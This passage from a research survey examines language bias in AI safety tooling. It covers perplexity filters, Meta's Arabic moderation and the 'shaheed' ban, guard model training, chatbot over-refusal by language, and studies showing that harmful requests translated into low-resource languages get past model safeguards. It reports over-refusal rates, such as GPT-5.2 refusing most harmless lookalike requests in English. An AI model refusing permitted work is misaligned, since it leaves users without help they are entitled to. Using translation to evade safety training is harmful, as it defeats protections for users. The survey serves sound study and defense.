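| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

On average, the filters flagged 6% to 9% of harmless English instructions, and the worst combination flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten harmless requests.

NVIDIA reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for its rule about the edges of a message and 7.4% for its rule about length. The lower rate suggests that a very high threshold can leave nearly all ordinary English unflagged. The edge rule also caught 49 of 50 attack strings, but this is weak evidence that it would catch new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those 50.

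Neither NVIDIA nor Jain and colleagues give separate results for languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas found that non-English tokens were among the causes of high perplexity in short, harmless prompts, along with code, mathematics and misspelled English. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but Alon and Kamfonas didn't count how many of these contained another language.

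The best-known evidence about non-native writers comes from research on AI-text detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran several detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays. When the researchers had GPT-4 enrich the vocabulary to sound more like a native speaker's, the average fell to 12% and the essays' perplexity rose.

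These detectors do the opposite of a gibberish filter, flagging text for being too predictable. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) explains that language models tend to write text that is predictable to other language models, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. The TOEFL essays were apparently flagged for this reason, so a filter that blocks high perplexity might pass them more easily than native writing. The TOEFL study shows that perplexity can put a group of writers at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that input filters block non-native English.

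Later tests of detectors don't show a consistent disadvantage for languages other than English. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a detector based on average log-probability and tuned on English had an F1 score of 65 on English, 68 on Arabic and 46 on Russian. Fast-DetectGPT, also tuned on English, did better on Russian (59) than on English (49). F1 combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, so we can't tell from these scores how many human-written texts each detector wrongly flagged.

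No published study seems to report false positive rates by language for perplexity filters or gibberish detectors. The tokenizer measurements, NVIDIA's warning and the way these filters work make a large disparity between languages likely, but this is still a prediction. The size of the disparity, and for some languages its direction, will depend on the scoring model and the flagging rule.

### Which attacks the filters catch

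The benefit is clearest for machine-generated gibberish. The filters that Jain and colleagues tested caught essentially all of it, and they held up fairly well when the attack software tried to keep perplexity low. In that case, the windowed filter missed about 20% of the strings, but lowering perplexity further made the attack ineffective.

Perplexity is less reliable for encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan measured the perplexity of their English prompts with three small, recent models and found that it didn't clearly separate the plain and encoded versions. Adding the ratio of characters to tokens made the separation clear.

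Filters that flag statistically unusual text largely miss fluent attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's model, found that perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas's classifier similarly missed all 23 human-written attack prompts in its test set.

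In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a sliding-window perplexity filter on 100 fluent attack prompts, mostly from public sources, for six newer models at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks. Because the records repeat the same 100 prompts, they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate attacks would be, and the filter could still catch a few percent of similar prompts. But lowering the threshold would probably not help much, because Pratap and colleagues found that the attacks were at least as predictable as ordinary text.

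The audit didn't include harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure false positives. Together with the earlier tests, it suggests that a perplexity filter will usually let through a fluent harmful request in English but may block a Swahili speaker's request for a pharmacy.

### Better models, separate thresholds or review

One remedy is to score messages with a model trained on the languages used on the service. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, found that replacing a somewhat more diverse scoring model with GPT-2 worsened results on multilingual text, and attributed this to GPT-2's focus on English. A multilingual model should assign the Swahili question a much higher probability. It will still predict some languages better than others, and its tokenizer will still split some languages into more pieces than others.

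Changing the unit doesn't remove the bias. Dividing by characters makes Chinese look less predictable than it is, because each Chinese character carries more meaning. Dividing by bytes favors scripts such as Khmer, which need about three bytes per character. *Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the total surprise of sentences with the same meaning. This works for evaluating models on translations, but a filter has no translation of the user's message to compare it with.

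Setting a separate threshold for each language avoids the need for a common scale. The operator chooses thresholds so that the filter flags the same share of legitimate messages in every language, and needs enough legitimate text in each language to do this. The software also has to identify the language correctly. This is hardest for short messages, messages that mix languages, and Hindi written in Latin letters, which are among the messages most likely to get unusual scores.

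Equal false positive rates don't guarantee equal protection. If the scoring model is so poor at Swahili that the Swahili threshold has to be 2,000, a random string that scores 1,500 will pass under that threshold but fail under the English one. Separate thresholds therefore work best when the scoring model is reasonably good at each language.

A filter can also send high-perplexity prompts to other defenses instead of blocking them, as Jain and colleagues suggest. A false positive then delays the answer instead of preventing it, as long as the next check works in the user's language. If the filter sends Swahili messages to a guard model that can't process Swahili or a human reviewer who can't read it, the user may be blocked anyway.

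## Legitimate text blocked by moderation systems, safety classifiers and chatbots

Social media moderation, guard models and chatbots' own refusals also block harmless text, but they depend mainly on what a text seems to mean, while character and perplexity filters respond to how it is written. Someone who writes Arabic with no look-alike characters or stray invisible ones can still have a post removed because a classifier misreads the dialect or a rule treats a common religious word as praise for terrorism.

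Researchers have studied these errors more than those of character filters, but they have measured different things, and few report a false positive rate for each language.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, civil society groups complained that Meta (then called Facebook) was restricting Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to carry it out. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) reports the findings.

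BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected users, studied data on moderation cases from Israel and Palestine, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. Nobody had data on how many posts in each language broke Meta's rules, so BSR could not calculate false positive rates or recall. It could still identify mistakes and compare their number per user. It published no figures because the data did not meet its standard for outside release.

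| Language | Harmless posts removed | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | More per user than in Hebrew | Some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas |
| Hebrew | Some posts and accounts restricted by mistake | More than in Arabic, as far as BSR could tell |

Arabic speakers therefore faced both kinds of error, which is typical of a weak classifier. If the classifier can't distinguish a news report about Hamas from praise of Hamas, it will remove some of the reports and leave up some of the praise. For Hebrew, by contrast, Meta had no working classifier for hostile speech, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis.

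The per-user comparison adjusts for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for how often each group's posts broke the rules, so it can't show how much of the gap came from worse moderation.

BSR suggests several causes. Palestinian Arabic is less common than other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts in it to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Meta's Arabic classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, so a misread post could also become a misleading training example. Hebrew is more standardized, and its reviewers usually know the language and the local context.

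Meta's policy on dangerous organizations also affected Palestinians more than others, partly because it follows American lists of terrorist groups. Hamas is on those lists and governs Gaza, so ordinary political talk there is more likely to involve a banned group. Better language technology can't fix this part of the problem, because the policy made no exception for praising such a group's work in government.

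A wrongful removal also added a strike to the user's account, which stayed unless the user appealed successfully. Strikes could make the account harder to find or place its posts lower in other people's feeds. Meta told users when it limited searches for their account but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts.

In the best-known error, a worker at an outsourcing company was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to Meta's hashtag blocklist. Search results then hid the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. This happened days after Israeli police had entered the mosque. The software correctly matched an entry that should never have been on the blocklist.

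BSR found unintentional bias in Meta's apparently neutral policies and practices, which affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no sign that Meta or its employees intended to disadvantage anyone.

### What Meta has changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action. The 16 include four things Meta was doing before the review, and Meta's "complete" category also covers partial implementation.

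The change most relevant to false positives is a system Meta launched in November 2024, which detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors as a result but doesn't publish error rates from before or after the change. It has dropped two other proposals, to explain penalties to users more specifically and to track hate speech against each group separately.

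In January 2025 Meta also announced that it would limit automatic scanning to illegal content and serious violations, and wait for user reports before acting on the rest. BSR's findings from 2021 may therefore no longer describe how often Meta removes harmless posts. But Meta counts terrorism among the serious violations, so it still scans automatically for the category that caused so many problems for Arabic speakers.

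### The ban on "shaheed"

The Arabic word شهيد, "shaheed", is usually translated as "martyr". People use it for someone who died in a war, an accident or a natural disaster, and it is also a given name. Many other languages have borrowed it. For years Meta removed every post that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed that the word always expressed praise.

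Meta believes this word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The rule made no exceptions for news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation, although Meta made these exceptions for other statements about the same people. Meta could remove a journalist's post for using a common Arabic term to report a death.

In March 2024 the Oversight Board concluded that the ban restricted far more speech than necessary, but it did not estimate how many removals were mistaken. Meta had acknowledged that it might be removing "significant amounts of speech not intended to praise a designated individual".

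Even a perfect classifier would have removed the harmless uses of the word that the rule forbade. When operators measure a filter against their own written rule, they count such removals as correct, so the filter can appear to have no false positives while blocking a lot of legitimate text.

The Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain a signal of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation would stay up.

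This approach requires more judgment and could let some praise of violence through. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that looser rules could spread content that supports terrorism, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its remaining rules. The Board had considered this risk. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, it delayed its opinion to check how people were using the word during the war, then kept its recommendations.

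Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) at first listed the main recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility". In July 2024 Meta said it would lift the blanket ban and use the Oversight Board's signals instead. The Board had also asked Meta to publish classifier results that people could compare across languages, which would make it much easier to judge whether the change worked.

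### Other languages and commercial services

In 2024 and 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, published studies of moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The studies rely largely on interviews and surveys, so they describe how people experience moderation but don't measure how often it goes wrong. A user whose post gets little attention may suspect that the platform hid it, but usually can't check.

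The Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia differs from Standard Arabic and often appears alongside French. Tamil has its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters. Quechua is a family of varieties with little digital text. A platform that says it supports "Arabic" or "Tamil" may therefore handle only some of what speakers write.

False positives also affect languages with plenty of data. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara and colleagues tested Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, and found that it gave German text higher scores than text in other languages. At the same threshold, moderation would have affected about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. German uses Latin letters and is among the best-resourced languages, so neither its script nor a lack of text explains the higher scores.

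This error is easier to correct than the "shaheed" rule. If German scores are too high but still rank toxic comments above harmless ones, a higher threshold for German removes most of the difference.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often treated group names, such as "black", as evidence of hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and too many replies that argue against hate. They also missed hate expressed through hints and coded phrases.

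### How guard models learn the wrong lesson

Most labelled examples available for training a guard model are in English. To cover other languages, developers usually translate these examples and keep the labels.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how NVIDIA did this for eight languages:

1. A language model separates general examples from those tied to a particular culture, which make up about a quarter.
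2. Another model adapts the second group. A question about a fake Social Security card, for instance, becomes one about a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document.
3. Google Translate translates everything.
4. The software translates each example back into English. If an English guard model then gives it a different label, the software discards it.

The last step addresses a direct cause of false positives. The guard labels "How do I pick a lock?" unsafe, but translating the question into Hindi and back produced "How do I open the lock?", which is harmless. If the Hindi version had kept its unsafe label, the new guard would have learned to flag harmless questions from people locked out of their own homes.

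Because this check works on English text, it can miss a Hindi translation that sounds threatening or rude but reads as harmless in English. Translation services also tend to produce standard written language, so a guard model's translated Arabic training data probably contains little of the dialects people use in messages.

After adapting an example in the second step, the developers keep it only if a panel of models gives it the same label as the original. This removes mistakes, but it also removes examples that really are harmful in one culture and harmless in another. A guard needs such examples to learn that a word like "shaheed" can be praise in one sentence and ordinary mourning in another.

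Training guard models on several languages helps. A guard that NVIDIA trained on English had an average F1 score of 64.2 across nine languages, while the new multilingual guard scored 84.2 and PolyGuard, built for 17 languages, scored 83.1. Joshi, Paul and colleagues also found that the new guard did about as well in languages it hadn't trained on, such as Italian, Korean and Finnish, but this is weak evidence of how it would do in Amharic or Yoruba.

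Because F1 merges misses and false alarms into one number, it can hide large differences in false positives. Suppose two guards each check 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages:

| Guard | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 740 | 0 | 85 | 0% |
| B | 950 | 284 | 85 | 28% |

Guard models usually come with a table of F1 scores by language, but an operator can't tell from it how many harmless Hindi or Arabic messages a guard will block. Some of the test sets behind the averages, such as MultiJail, contain only unsafe prompts, so a guard that flagged every message would score 100 on them.

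### A test with asylum questions in English and Farsi

One small experiment allows a rough count of false positives in two languages. For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each in English and Farsi (Persian). Three chatbots answered all 60 versions. Three guard models then judged the answers against a written policy, available in both languages. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, rated the same answers for comparison.

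The guards checked the chatbots' answers, not the users' questions, but a false positive can still keep a useful answer from the user.

One of the guards, GPT-5-nano, gave each answer a pass or a fail. The table shows how many of the 30 answers in each row failed.

| Chatbot | Language of answer | Failed by the human rater | Failed by the guard, English policy | Failed by the guard, Farsi policy |
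|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Farsi | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Farsi | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | English | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Small | Farsi | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Mistral Small | English | 0 | 11 | 3 |

In three rows the human rater passed every answer, so every answer the guard failed was a false positive by that rater's standard. The guard failed 7% to 13% of Gemini's Farsi answers, 3% to 10% of its English answers, and 10% to 37% of Mistral's English answers. Each range is based on only 30 answers and one person's ratings. A passing score also allowed up to three violations, so some of these false positives may just reflect the guard's stricter reading of the policy.

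With the English policy, the guard failed 18 of 90 English answers and 11 of 90 Farsi ones. With the Farsi policy, it failed 7 English answers and 13 Farsi ones, so it was not consistently harsher on Farsi. It seems to have been stricter when the policy and the answer were in the same language, but in a sample this small that could be due to chance.

The other two guards, FlowJudge and Glider, gave scores. FlowJudge was more lenient than the human rater, and for two of the three chatbots it was clearly more lenient in Farsi than in English, so it probably missed more bad answers in Farsi. Glider was stricter than the rater in both languages. Its scores were further below the rater's in Farsi for two chatbots and in English for the third. An operator could therefore get more false positives in Farsi from one guard and more missed violations from another.

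Translating the policy changed many verdicts. Glider's score for the same answer moved by at least two points in 22 to 32 of 60 cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano switched between pass and fail in 6 to 13 of 60. FlowJudge's score moved by two points in at most two cases, but it approves nearly everything, so it would look consistent anyway.

The guards' explanations show how some errors arise. Someone in Croatia asked in Farsi whether the authorities could force them to unlock their phone, and mentioned that they were thinking of buying a new one. GPT-5-nano failed the chatbot's answer on the grounds that it described ways to evade the police. Pakzad and Nissani think GPT-5-nano had trouble separating the user's question from the answer, especially in Farsi. Glider sometimes flagged answers for names and terms they didn't contain, more often when the policy or the text was in Farsi.

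### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

A chatbot can refuse a harmless request even if no separate guard has flagged it. Rates of this over-refusal range from zero to more than 70% in recent studies, mainly because the studies used very different questions.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in English and several African languages. It mainly concerns harmful requests but also includes 100 harmless ones that closely resemble them. For example, the harmless request "Offer a guide on how to get an edge in online exams" is paired with a request for help with cheating. The study sorted the replies into answers, refusals and off-target replies, in which the model neither helped nor refused, often because it seemed not to understand.

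The table averages their results for eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 48% | 13% |
| Swahili | 38% | 45% | 18% |
| Igbo | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Hausa | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Amharic | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Chichewa | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Yoruba | 29% | 33% | 38% |

The models refused most often in English and least often in Yoruba, yet Yoruba speakers were the least likely to get an answer. The main difference was in off-target replies, which rose from 13% in English to an average of 28% in the African languages.

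GPT-5.2 was the extreme case, refusing 72% of the harmless requests in English, compared with 45% in Amharic and 54% to 68% in the other five African languages. It also answered fewer of them in English than in any of the six African languages. It seems to refuse when it recognizes suspicious wording, which it does best in English.

These rates are probably higher than most users encounter, since few ordinary requests are one or two words away from a harmful one. The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 assigned them, and in a check on replies to harmful requests it agreed with native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues report no such check for the harmless requests.

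*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on plainer questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is, using 125 harmless prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Overall, the models refused only about 4% to 9% of the prompts, but Mistral-7B v0.2, a small model from 2023, refused 77 of the 125 in Punjabi (61.6%).

That figure is an outlier. The next highest rate was 33.6%, for Qwen 1.5 in Hindi, and Mistral's rates in Bengali and Odia were 30.4% and 24.0%. The problem isn't limited to old or very small models, since Llama 4, from 2025, refused 23.2% of the harmless prompts in Telugu.

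Mistral refused 35% of all prompts, harmful and harmless, and still gave unsafe answers to 46%. Like Meta's Arabic classifiers, it both blocked legitimate text and allowed harmful text in the same languages.

The medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026) found almost no refusals. It asked four models open-ended medical questions and analyzed 400 answers in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused eight questions in Zulu (2.0%), six in Swahili (1.5%) and none in English. These counts are small, but the difference between Zulu and English is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 questions across all nine languages (0.06%), neither of them in Zulu or Swahili.

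HealMed counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. Many people who are not refused still get a poor answer. In a related test of ten models, including several weaker open ones, 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms, 53% had serious problems with fluency and 31% were partly or wholly in the wrong language. GPT-5.4 did about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, so not every model still gives worse answers in those languages.

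### A case where English fares worse

Some harmless tasks require a chatbot to handle offensive text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, as a moderator might. In English, nine models refused between 3% and 32% of these requests, depending on the model and the collection of posts.

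Refusal rates were lower in most of the other languages. Chinese had the lowest rates, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Spanish was the exception, and one model refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts. The gaps are partly due to each language having a different collection of posts.

Im and colleagues also looked at what triggered the refusals. For each topic they calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = share of refused posts that mention the topic ÷ share of all posts that mention it

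A ratio above 1 means that the chatbots refused more posts on a topic than the number of such posts would predict. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political views. Swear words mattered less, since only about a fifth of the refused posts in the collection with the highest refusal rates contained any. Like the commercial moderation services, the chatbots seem to treat the name of a group as a warning sign.

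When Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in Chinese and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. They think the low rate probably means that the models don't recognize harmful content in Chinese, which would also make them less safe in that language. The low rate is good news for Chinese speakers only if the models still refuse harmful requests in Chinese.

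### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Harmless requests | What counts as a refusal | Range of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues | Worded like harmful ones | Explicit refusals, with off-target replies separate | 15% to 72% |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Ordinary questions | Clear refusals, with vague replies separate | 4% to 9% overall, up to 61.6% |
| *HealMed* | Medical questions | Explicit refusals with no useful content | 0% to 2.0% |
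| Im and colleagues | Rewriting hate speech | Refusals and answers with added moral advice | 0.4% to over 40% |

The type of request probably has the most effect on whether a model refuses. A model that reacts to suspicious words will often refuse a question about gaining an advantage in exams, but rarely one about a medicine.

Newer models don't always refuse less. In the medical test, GPT-5.4 refused less often than GPT-4o. On the requests that resembled harmful ones, GPT-5.2 refused more often than GPT-4o in English and in all six African languages. OpenAI's newer models seem to have become more helpful with medical questions and more cautious with suspicious wording, but no study tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same requests.

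The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Counting everyone who got no answer from the eight models in the African study would raise the failure rate to 60% in English and to an average of about 68% in the African languages. It would also reverse the order of the languages, because English has the most refusals but the fewest failures overall.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri stopped each reply after 200 tokens, which may have affected the South Asian results because their judge could label an incomplete reply as ambiguous. Qwen 1.5 had the highest share of ambiguous replies, 54%, in Odia. If Qwen 1.5's tokenizer splits Odia as finely as the newer Qwen3's does, 200 tokens would hold only about as much Odia as 20 tokens of English, and many replies would end mid-sentence.

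The two researchers tested whether tokenizers could explain the differences between languages and found that two multilingual tokenizers recognized everything in their prompts. But the chatbots they evaluated use neither tokenizer, and a tokenizer can recognize every character and still split words into many pieces.

### Where disguise comes into it

Almost none of the errors in these studies involve look-alikes, mixed scripts or invisible characters. Removing every character filter would not have restored the posts that said "shaheed", lowered Perspective's scores for German or made a chatbot answer a question about exams. Operators investigating why they block harmless Arabic or Yoruba messages should check their rules, word lists and classifiers as well as their Unicode handling.

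Script encoding may still contribute to chatbots' failures. Akinode and colleagues suspect that off-target replies are common in Amharic because tokenizers split its script into so many pieces. But on the harmless requests, chatbots did slightly worse in Yoruba and Chichewa, which both use Latin letters, than in Amharic. A shortage of training data better explains the results in those two languages.

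If a word list entry is already too broad, as #AlAqsa was, character folding makes it match even more harmless text. For example, a filter that catches every variant spelling of "shaheed" will also catch more people named Shahid.

Wrongful removals can lead ordinary people to disguise what they write. During the crisis of May 2021, some Arabic speakers left out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters, hoping that moderation software would not recognize their words. Readers could usually still understand the text from context.

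A filter could catch Arabic written without dots by removing the dots from both the message and its word list before comparing them, but this would create many false matches. Without dots, the words for "house" (بيت), "girl" (بنت) and "it sprouted" (نبت) look the same. If the filter instead treated missing dots as a sign of bad intent, it would penalize people who dropped them because the platform kept removing their legitimate posts. Disguised text is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing in a language where moderation often makes mistakes.

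## How much less safe models are in other languages

A harmful request in plain Zulu contains no characters that a character filter would flag. Whether the user gets an unsafe answer depends on the model itself and on any guard model that understands Zulu.

Studies from 2023 found that models were less safe in almost every language other than English. Newer studies found that some models refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, but others are least safe in English.

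### The first measurements, in 2023

The most quoted figure comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. They machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages and labeled GPT-4's replies by hand. The table shows some of their results.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear reply |
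|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The 79% figure counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4 complied in at least one of the first four languages. No single language reached that rate, and the average for the four is 35%.

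The 79% is a pooled figure, but people often compare it with the "under 15%" for languages with more data, which is a ceiling for single languages. Pooled the same way, the four high-resource languages reached 11%. Their average was 3%, so the gap was large by either measure.

GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani were often unclear because it identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Excluding unclear replies, it complied with 86% of the Hmong requests, more than in Zulu (76%). A model that learned more Hmong without also learning to refuse in it could therefore become less safe.

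*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when someone simply asks a harmful question in their own language. The team collected 315 English prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. The resulting test set, MultiJail, is still widely used.

GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT model both gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English prompts. GPT-4's rate was 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, 4.1% in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT's rates for the same three groups were 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%. GPT-4's rate in Bengali, 12.7%, was close to the 13.3% that Yong and colleagues measured for the same version of the model with different prompts.

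Deng and colleagues also report an unsafe rate of 79.05% for GPT-4, which is easy to confuse with the other 79%. In that test, they added an English text designed to defeat safety training and counted a prompt as a success if it worked in any language. With that text, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 28% in English alone.

The third early study, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), introduced XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in six of them.

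| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |

All four models were safest in English, but a large supply of text in a language didn't guarantee safety. Japanese is among the best-resourced languages, yet the models were much less safe in it than in French. Wang and colleagues point out that a language can have plenty of text and still make up little of a model's training data. Llama 2's training data, for instance, was only 0.13% Chinese.

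XSafety's rates can't be compared directly with MultiJail's. Many of XSafety's prompts are insults, opinions or multiple-choice questions, so an answer may count as "unsafe" because it agrees with a prejudiced remark. ChatGPT judged most of the answers after translation into English, and human checkers found its judgments correct 88.5% of the time. With that many errors, a difference of one or two points between French and German means little.

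### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe rate alone doesn't show why a model does badly in a language. In Swahili, for example, the model's safety training may not have carried over, the prompts may be badly translated, or a few prompts may cause unusual trouble in that language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes.

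The Stanford team tested 16 commercial models from five families. They ran most of the models at four settings, which differed mainly in how much randomness they allowed, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. A student can fail an exam question because the student is weak or because the question is hard, and the method estimates both from the pattern of answers. Here the models are the students, and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability that configuration j responds safely to prompt i in language L is:

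P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

- **θⱼ** is how safe the configuration is in general.
- **δⱼL** is how much safer or less safe this configuration is in language L than in English.
- **βᵢ** is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- **γL** is the extra difficulty that language L adds to every prompt.
- **τᵢL** is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
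- **αᵢ** is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose a configuration has θ = 2, and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. The probability of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has γ = 0.5 and the configuration has δ = −0.3 there, the probability falls to σ(1.2), or 77%. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in Swahili, it falls to σ(−0.8), or 31%. This invented example shows how a model can be fairly safe in a language overall and still fail badly on one prompt.

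The data can't fully separate γ from τ, because a language that makes every prompt harder produces the same results as many prompts that each happen to be harder in that language. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. In tests on simulated data, this selection worked well when some prompts were harder and others easier outside English. But when half of all prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. The estimates of τ are therefore less certain than the raw unsafe rates.

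### Models that were least safe in English

Most of the commercial models had low unsafe rates. The second column gives the range across configurations, averaged over all ten languages.

| Family | Unsafe responses | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

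Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. Many of them are the same model at different settings, so the fairer count comes from Zhang and colleagues' comparison using one setting per model, in which 6 of 16 models were least safe in English. GPT models often followed the older pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok had by far the largest reversal. It gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the versions without a separate reasoning stage, which responded unsafely to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

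Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why Grok gave fewer harmful answers in Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for replies in which Grok said it couldn't read the language, answered in an unrelated one or was clearly off topic. These made up about 2% of replies in the three low-resource languages, with the highest share in Javanese (4%). Removing them changed each unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, so English remained clearly the least safe. The check could miss a fluent answer to a slightly misunderstood question, but the researchers also read 300 pairs of replies and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the other language.

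They repeated the analysis with XSafety prompts and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. They take this as confirmation, but eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight GPT configurations now did. A model's least safe language therefore depends partly on the prompts. Nobody has yet explained the reversal, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

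A low average can also hide problems with particular prompts. After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The hardest tended to involve physical things, such as theft and weapons, rather than abstract topics such as discrimination. In low-resource languages, models also more often gave a safe answer to a prompt on one run and an unsafe answer on the next, so testing each prompt only once gives a less reliable result in Swahili than in English.

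### What bad translation explains

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality had little to do with the gaps. It explained about 1% of the variation in τ, the part specific to a prompt and language.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations from MultiJail and found problems in 11% of them, but a few errors had large effects. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car had become one about how to warm a car up, and the models responded "safely" only 43% of the time. Answering the Bengali question as written may not be a safety failure. In another Bengali prompt, the word for illegal drugs had become the word for medicine.

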